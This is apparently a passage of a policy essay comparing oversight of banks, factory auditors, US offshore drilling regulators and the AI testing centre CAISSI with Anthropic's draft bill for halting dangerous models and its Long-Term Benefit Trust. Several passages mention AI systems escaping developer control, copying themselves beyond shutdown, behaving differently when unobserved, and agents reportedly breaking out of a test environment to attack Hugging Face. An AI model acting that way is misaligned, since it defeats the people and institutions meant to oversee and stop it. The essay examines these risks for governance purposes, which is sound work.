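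However, the result comes from very few banks. The full sample contained 372, but the researchers knew the reporting line for only 85, mostly larger ones. At seven of these the risk officer reported to the board, and at six to the chief executive. Share returns varied so much across the full sample (the standard deviation was about 36 percentage points) that two random groups of seven and six banks could easily differ by 20 points by chance. Adjusting for size, capital and other features removed some of this noise, but one or two unusual banks could still have shaped the result.

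Aebi and colleagues also found that share returns during the crisis were no better at banks where the risk officer sat on the executive board, or at those with a separate risk committee. Banks with more independent directors did no better either, and in some analyses they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that, before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked. Having the risk officer report to the board therefore helps only if the board wants to hear about danger.

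Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 bank holding companies that owned 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combined six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
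- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The index measures the risk officer's standing and the board's attention but not the reporting line, so it cannot confirm what Aebi and colleagues found.

The main outcome was tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 5% lower tail risk the following year, or roughly 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Comparing each bank with itself over time showed a reduction of about 13%, which would bring it to 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

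Banks with strong controls at first appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, as the theory predicts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted more fully for bank size.

### Cautious banks may choose both

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more power. Banks with powerful risk officers would then take fewer risks even if the officers had no effect on risk-taking.

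An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 cautious banks, each with a 10% chance of a serious loss, and 100 bold ones, each with a 40% chance. The risk officer reports to the board at 80 of the cautious banks but only 20 of the bold ones, and this reporting line has no effect on losses. We would expect 16 serious losses among the 100 banks whose risk officer reports to the board (8 at cautious banks and 8 at bold ones), and 34 among the other 100. The reporting line would seem to cut losses by more than half.

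Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that real banks differ in this way. Banks with especially high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it faster than other banks. If banks had mostly built controls to match their risks, or learned from their losses, the worst-hit banks should have improved the most.

Comparing each bank with itself over time deals with part of this problem, because a culture that never changes cannot explain a change in risk. But a new chief executive might cut risky business and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from the changes that other banks of similar size had made after 1998, and the link with lower risk remained. This helps, though banks of similar size also face similar regulators and markets, which could affect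 their later risks directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk officers restrain banks and that changing attitudes to risk affect both the officer's strength and the bank's risk, but they say the two effects are hard to tell apart.

Aebi and colleagues were even less able to isolate the effect of reporting lines. They used 2006 data to explain results in 2007 and 2008, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out that some other difference between the banks explained the results.

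The bank studies also measure success mostly by how the banks and their shareholders fared. An AI developer could do well for its shareholders for years while imposing a growing risk on everyone else, so a reviewer who protects the company may not protect the public.

### Assigning auditors to AI developers

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. They concluded that effective AI audits are likely to need auditors whom the audited company does not select or pay, as well as clear standards, access to the systems and openness about results. A public body could meet the first condition by choosing each developer's auditor and paying the fee from a levy on developers. Legislators who write AI audits into state law will have to decide whether to require this or let developers hire their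 own auditors.

Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator randomly assign auditors to factories every year and set the auditors' pay. The regulator could make the assignments in a spreadsheet, and it already charged factories for the tests it ran itself. The paperwork would be similarly easy for an AI regulator.

The conflict of interest is much the same in both settings, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Gujarat already had qualifications, certificates and compulsory rotation for auditors, but they still reported false readings on a large scale. A government that only licensed AI auditors and let developers choose among them could easily get the same result.

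Raji and colleagues argue that a company can also distort even a competent outsider's audit by controlling how the results are published. They cite an audit that HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned from a consulting firm. In Gujarat, the regulator received the full report. A central pool of money for AI audits would achieve less if the developer could still edit the findings before their release.

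Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of similar factories and many certified auditors. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations that can test their models, and an expert in biological weapons may not be able to test a model's hacking skills. Each type of risk would need its own lottery, perhaps among two or three candidates. A developer would soon know all of them, and might offer the ones it liked future work or a job. The public body would also need rules on what an assessor may accept from a developer between audits.

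AI assessors also depend more on the company under review for access than pollution auditors do. A pollution auditor can take a sample at the outlet pipe, but an AI assessor needs the developer to provide the model, the computing power and often the records of earlier tests. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, whereas outside reviewers of AI have struggled to get it. If a public body assigned an assessor without securing access, the assessor would be independent but able to examine very little.

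The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit and an accepted way to measure particulates, so a second team could show that the first was wrong. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. If a developer keeps an exact copy of a model and its settings, a second assessor can give it the same thousand dangerous requests and count how many it answers. This is easier in one way than rechecking a factory, whose emissions may change between visits. But assessors have no agreed way to measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently if nothing indicated that it was being watched. Two honest and competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions on either question.

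Paying for accuracy could even do harm in such cases. If a public body paid assessors more when they agreed with the second team, each team would have a reason to use the tests it expected the other to use. They would agree more often, but both would miss whatever those tests did not cover.

Planting a known flaw, as GAO did with its fake study, would avoid this problem. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, in which an employer who suspects a cashier slips an extra $20 into the till and sees whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat this would have meant asking some factories to pollute more, which the researchers thought might be impractical. A regulator of AI could pay assessors for finding a planted flaw instead of for agreeing with one another. However, this would measure only their skill at finding the kinds of flaw somebody had thought to plant.

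## One government authority in charge: offshore drilling and AI testing in the United States

Duflo and colleagues recommend that a public body choose and pay the auditors in Gujarat. Such a system would depend heavily on that body, which has political superiors and may have its own reasons to go easy on an industry. The US government once put a single agency in charge of offshore drilling, broke it up after a disaster, and reunited most of it in 2026. In the same year, the White House tightened its control over the small federal centre that tests AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, meanwhile circulated a draft bill that would let only one department request a halt to a dangerous model and only one court order it.

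### The Minerals Management Service

For nearly 30 years, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to energy companies, collected revenue for the government and enforced safety and environmental rules, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle*. The revenue was among the federal government's most important sources of income apart from taxes, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)*. An MMS official who delayed an unsafe project therefore also delayed money that the agency had to collect.

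The department knew of misconduct at MMS by 2008, when its inspector general reported that agency employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil over three months, the largest offshore spill in American history, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties accused MMS of lax oversight and cosy ties with the industry, and its director resigned in May.

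The Obama administration blamed the agency's complex and sometimes conflicting missions. In 2011 the administration replaced MMS with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over inspections. It moved revenue collection to a separate office.

Conflicting missions may be only part of the explanation. Members of both parties also criticised MMS for failing to collect all the royalties that companies owed, which looks more like regulatory capture than like sacrificing safety for revenue. Splitting the agency gives safety inspectors a boss who doesn't sell leases, but it doesn't stop them from becoming friendly with the companies they inspect.

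GAO reported in 2016 that restructuring at BSEE, the safety bureau created in the split, had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated incidents and enforced its rules. No American offshore spill since 2010 has been as large as Deepwater Horizon, but spills on that scale are too rare for this to show that the reform worked.

### Leasing and safety reunited

On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would merge the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating it on 10 July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Revenue collection stays separate, so the government has restored only part of the old agency, but it has reunited the two jobs that matter most for safety. Three years earlier, the department had moved in the opposite direction by transferring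 safety oversight of offshore wind from BOEM to BSEE (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

Supporters of the merger have a reasonable complaint about the split. Both bureaus administered the same law, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, said that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistency and delay. A company that needs approval from both has to wait for the slower one and may receive conflicting instructions. A single agency could also pass its inspectors' findings to the officials who plan the next lease sale.

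*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO in July to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. When leasing and safety were in separate bureaus, a dispute between their staffs could go to officials above both. The head of the new agency can now settle it alone. That person also has a demanding leasing schedule, because Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades. Accidents prevented by careful inspection are much harder to count than lease sales.

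Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* reports that the department promised "no regulatory rollbacks" during the transition. On 3 August, less than a month after Burgum's order, the department used the new agency to propose changes that would "modernize and refine" the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. The proposal is poor evidence against the merger, because the administration wanted more drilling in Alaska anyway and could have proposed the same changes through two bureaus.

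The merger was easy because the 2011 reform had left both bureaus in the Interior Department, where one cabinet secretary had authority over both and could combine them by signing an order. The reform separated the safety inspectors from the people who sold leases, but the inspectors still answered to the political leadership that wanted the leases sold.

### A small testing centre moves towards the White House

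The federal centre that tests AI models has a similar problem. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and developers submit their models voluntarily. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Paul Christiano of OpenAI's safety committee is a senior adviser there.

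On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* reported that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The article relied on two anonymous former officials. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The White House had been increasing its influence for months:

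- In April it forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. His replacement resigned after a few months.
- Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- In May, White House officials told the centre to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.
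- In June, Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- In October, news emerged of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

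Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, fears that officials will treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and will neglect risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. This argument is serious because CAISI has never had a veto. It can only advise, so it depends on powerful people listening, and they may pay more attention to a warning from a colleague nearby than to a report from another department.

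The order of events weakens both accounts a little. The centre stopped publishing in June, months before the plan to move its officials became public, so the move cannot have caused it to stop. The White House could already dismiss the director and stop the reports when the centre formally answered only to Commerce. The old arrangement that critics want to preserve had therefore already failed to protect the centre. But without publishing, the centre has also lost its other source of influence, since a public report can put pressure on a developer even when nobody in the White House wants to act.

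Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals. The centre could leave out such details and still publish the model's name, the kinds of test it ran and its overall judgement. If it did so after the move, and its budget grew, the optimists would have a much better case.

Changing the law could protect the centre more than restoring the old reporting line. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would establish the centre by statute and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is ten times its current annual budget. If the bill passed, an administration could not abolish the centre without Congress, though it might still choose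 a compliant director.

### How hard it would be to halt a model

Anthropic's draft bill concerns the power to stop a model rather than test it. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. The fullest explanation of its halting procedure comes from Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. The government would have to take these steps:

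1. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case explaining how the model could cause a catastrophe and when.
2. The department takes the case to the federal district court in Washington, DC.
3. It shows that the danger is imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The model must threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.
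4. The judge decides every question afresh, without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who examined the model.
5. The order expires after 45 days, and the department must prove its case again to renew it.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other federal agency could suspend a model under the draft. The draft would also override state laws on safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Nothing connects this clause to the part that overrides state law, so the bill, read literally, would let the states keep that power. Wiblin thinks the clause makes sense only if Anthropic meant to take it away.

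The imminence requirement could cause the most trouble. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly count as imminent. A court can wait until an ordinary hazard is close, because a factory with a gas leak, for example, can still shut down that afternoon. A model that has copied itself to computers around the world may be impossible to shut down, so the best time to act could be months earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

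Nathan Calvin of Encode, who helped write the audit of OpenAI's agreements, objected to another rule. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft requires the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running. The imbalance is real, but perhaps smaller than it sounds, because the department would already have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

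Critics usually compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. That bill also overrides some state laws, but it would let the government license evaluators and set rules for them, and it would make a dangerous model easier to stop. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Those payments would recreate the conflict of interest behind Gujarat's false readings.

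The draft is stronger than FRONTIER in other ways. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on evaluators' access to information, as quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would let a court stop a developer from using a model internally or releasing it. Developers would also have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and gained access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

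### Anthropic's defence and its later proposals

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company had taken the thresholds from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

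Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Some critics accept that this history explains the high bar. Bullock noted that a president who disliked an AI company could easily misuse an emergency power to shut down its models, even if Congress had intended the power for safety.

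It is less clear that the draft would have protected Anthropic. Cimino said it would not replace the export controls the government used to stop the company's models in June. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a provision barring any other federal agency from independently halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. A court might have to decide whether that provision covers export controls that have the same effect.

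Distrust of the federal government is also a poor reason to limit the states. If Anthropic feared that a president might punish a cautious company, it should also have feared that a president might protect a reckless one. Under the draft, a Commerce Secretary could block the only federal route to a halt by refusing to sign.

Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its own model. Wiblin pointed out that neither role would let a state order a halt.

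Anthropic took a different position in California. On 15 October, the day before the leak, it proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model's deployment, internal use or further development, but only after an independent check confirmed the risk of catastrophe. The company also suggested that developers pay for evaluations through a common fund run by the state, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI instead asked California to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. This would work faster than a court, but it leaves the decision to the developer unless someone else can enforce the duty.

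The two Anthropic proposals are compatible if the company wanted states to have this power only until Congress passed a federal law. That was roughly its position in June, when it said Congress should not override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Critics reply that the leaked draft was weaker than that framework, so by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have overridden state laws.

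On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that went further. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could add stricter rules (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). If Anthropic adds these proposals to its bill, it will have answered the main objections to the October draft.

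### Who should be able to stop a model

Developers have good reasons to want one authority. With different rules in each state, they might have to write several versions of the safety report for one model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters of a federal standard expect it to reduce this fragmentation. Experts are also scarce, and if the federal government gives its own testing centre only $10 million a year, most states are unlikely to build a good one.

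Several authorities can also fail to share what they know, as the FAA's offices did with Boeing's MCAS software. A single authority at least makes it clear who failed to act.

The patchwork of state laws may burden companies less than they fear. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among lawmakers on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law review article, argues that federal and state governments should share authority because states can experiment and respond to local needs. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

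The drawbacks of having several authorities depend on what power each one has. When a company needs permission from every agency, as with overlapping offshore permits, each extra agency can delay a harmless project. When any one agency can seek an emergency halt, the others add little delay unless they use that power, and the danger is that one of them will use it wrongly.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose three authorities decide independently, and each acts against a dangerous model 60% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. They share a single court hearing, and the court grants 90% of justified requests and 20% of mistaken ones.

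| Who can halt a model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, acting alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three authorities, acting alone | 94% | 14% |
| One authority, with a court's approval | 54% | 1% |
| Any of three authorities, with a court's approval | 84% | 3% |

Three authorities that must convince one court stop far more dangerous models than a single authority acting alone, and make fewer mistakes. The advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same evaluator's report or if the court demands nearly impossible proof. But the example suggests that most of the protection against abuse should come from the court, rather than from letting only one authority ask it to stop a model.

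Wiblin proposes something similar. If Congress insists on a federal system, he would let state attorneys general petition the same Washington court as the Commerce Secretary. Companies would still face one legal standard, and a single official could no longer prevent a case from being heard.

Eight states are already suing OpenAI and have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's second article. Such requests can be too broad, because a developer also needs to test a model to find out whether its safeguards work. A judge can narrow an order that goes too far, but if only one official may request an order and that official declines, the judge has no request to consider.

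An attorney general would also need evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Congress could require the evaluator to send the same warning, in confidence, to the states that can petition the court. Without that warning, state officials would depend on leaks, the developer's disclosures or a federal testing centre that no longer publishes its results.

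## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's draft bill would have one cabinet secretary decide whether to ask a court to halt a dangerous model, but the company divides control over itself more widely. A group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the votes on nearly everything else. Anthropic described this arrangement in its October 2026 share prospectus, before a planned stock market listing. The trustees influence safety by choosing directors who can overrule management, but they don't approve models.

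### How the trust works

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, explains why this legal form matters, using Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer. But they would also decide how much weight the public benefit deserves, so it matters who sits on the board.

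The trust's power to elect directors comes from a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit. The share pays them nothing and they cannot sell it. At first they could elect one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to two and then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave them that majority.

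The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. Parallax's *The Trust*, an unsigned blog post, adds that they hold no shares and draw no salary, but the salary claim needs a better source.

Four people were trustees in late October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

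- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist

None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. His successors can ask hard questions, but they will need help to judge whether a test of a model was sound.

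The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient as a trustee. But a trustee who owns no shares in Anthropic can still hope to work there, which could tempt them to be lenient. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before taking a job at the company would reduce that temptation.

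### What the trust cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove him, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, then wait for those directors to act. Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. Trustees who dislike what the directors do have to remove them.

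It is less clear whether the trust can block decisions directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop important ones. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), based on the company's September certificate of incorporation, suggests the trust has less power. Anthropic must tell it in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, so the trust's directors have time to try to prevent them. Both accounts could be right if an unpublished agreement gives the trust more power than the certificate does.

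### The powers beside the trust

The prospectus sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its own directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
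| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

Class F, like Class T, consists of one share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so four founders who agree can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, but they cannot use it to choose the trust's directors. Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause.

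The special share starts to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. But reaching that point could take many years, and the most important decisions about AI may come sooner.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust apparently elected both, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the founders. It is unclear whether they can halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

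Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one party holds most of the power to elect the board. Anthropic qualifies because outsiders hold that power through the trust, so it can put an insider on the committee.

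### A vote with one seat empty

In early October, before the listing, the board had seven seats, according to loops. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest.

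Suppose management wants to release a model, and the three directors elected by the trust want to delay it. If the other three directors back management, the vote is 3 to 3. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would then decide in favour of release. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who favoured the delay, the board would have voted 4 to 3 to delay.

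So the trust's directors had to win over one of the other three, while management did not have to persuade anyone. Real directors may not split this neatly. Hastings might consider the model safe, or Razavi might want more tests.

By this count, the trust's appointees held a majority for only a few weeks, from mid-April until Kreps left in May. They then went without one for more than four months while the seat stayed empty, and the trust's right to elect a majority protected nobody during that time. The trustees could have filled the seat, although they were short of members too, with only three of their five places filled in April.

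### What changed with the listing

The Straits Times reported in September that the trust would elect four of the seven directors after the listing. In November La Nación described a more complicated arrangement for the fourth:

| Who chooses the director | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one seat empty) | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
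| Holders of common stock | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Holders of preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

The trust nominates the seventh director, but the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. A director whom both sides trust could judge disputes between them well. But the trust no longer chooses a majority of the board by itself, and Gadinis warns that it may be unable to remove a majority.

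This makes it even harder to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees could replace their own three directors with people determined to do it, but the board would need a fourth vote. That vote would have to come from either a director elected by the founders or someone the founders' committee had accepted.

The two sides might also fail to agree on a seventh director, and the board could again split 3 to 3. It is unclear whether the chief executive's tie-break survived the listing. If it did, the founders would lose little by rejecting one nominee after another.

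Without the tie-break, a tied motion would normally fail. A tie would therefore stop a release that needed the board's approval, but not one that management could make unless the board objected. Anthropic could protect the trust's position by requiring the board's approval for its riskiest releases.

### Who could overrule or dissolve the trust

loops found nothing in the September certificate that lets other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version, came to a similar conclusion, although its author thought it "seems crazy" that the stock could last forever unless the trust gave it up.

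But the certificate is only one of the documents that matter. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes three ways to amend the trust, including a supermajority vote of stockholders. A law paper discussed by Fortune (2026) calls the investors' power to end the trust an important difference from OpenAI. The rules for such a vote must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote in October.

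The founders' new share could make this power much easier to use. If it counts in full towards the supermajority, which is uncertain, nobody could reach the threshold without the founders, since the other shares carry only 49.9% of the votes. But the founders could reach a two-thirds threshold with a third of those other votes, a 75% threshold with half of them, and an 85% threshold with about 70%. Some of those votes would be their own, because they also own Class A shares. If the trust agreement leaves the special share out of the count, the founders would need support from many more outside investors. An investor can't tell how secure the trust is without knowing both the threshold and how to count the votes.

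Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on special matters, and overruling the trust is presumably one of them. Their votes depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say may care more about the mission than ordinary investors do. But the trust might have to disagree with the founders when the employees support the founders, as OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman in 2023.

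According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if the Class T share disappeared or fell into the wrong hands. But outsiders would no longer choose the people responsible for carrying out that duty.

loops also wanted Anthropic to publish the voting agreement that the trust has apparently signed, because it might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the trust could have a right to elect directors without a free choice of whom to elect. On 22 October, shortly before Anthropic's public filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Gadinis expects a listed Anthropic to reveal more, partly because investors will keep asking.

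### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks. As quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outrun its safeguards. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses passing the sirens, meaning it was supposed to hold when Anthropic would most want to break it.

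On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version without this pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change has serious arguments in its favor. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. Parallax argues that a fixed limit also gave Anthropic a reason to misreport how close its models were to that limit. But competition was an obvious possibility in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is worth much less if it lapses whenever a rival is close behind.

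It is unclear what the trustees did about this. In February their appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so even if they all opposed the change, they would have needed another director's vote to stop it. The trustees could still have advised against it, or replaced directors who supported it. Even if they said nothing in public, they may have objected in private and lost.

The trustees may also have agreed with the change. Defenders of the trust could reasonably count that as a success, since independent trustees are free to decide that a rule has stopped working. But the public can only credit the trust with that judgement if it knows the trustees made it. Anthropic could have briefly stated whether it consulted them beforehand, and what they advised, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

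The change made the trust more important. The old policy called for a pause whoever sat on the board. Now somebody has to decide whether a danger justifies stopping and whether Anthropic is far enough ahead to do so. Management knows the most about both questions, but it has the most to lose from a pause.

### Real appointments, few visible objections

Defenders can point out that the trust has used its main power to elect directors such as Hastings and Narasimhan, who built their reputations elsewhere and don't depend on Anthropic for a career. The law paper that Fortune discussed rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but does not claim that Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and profit.

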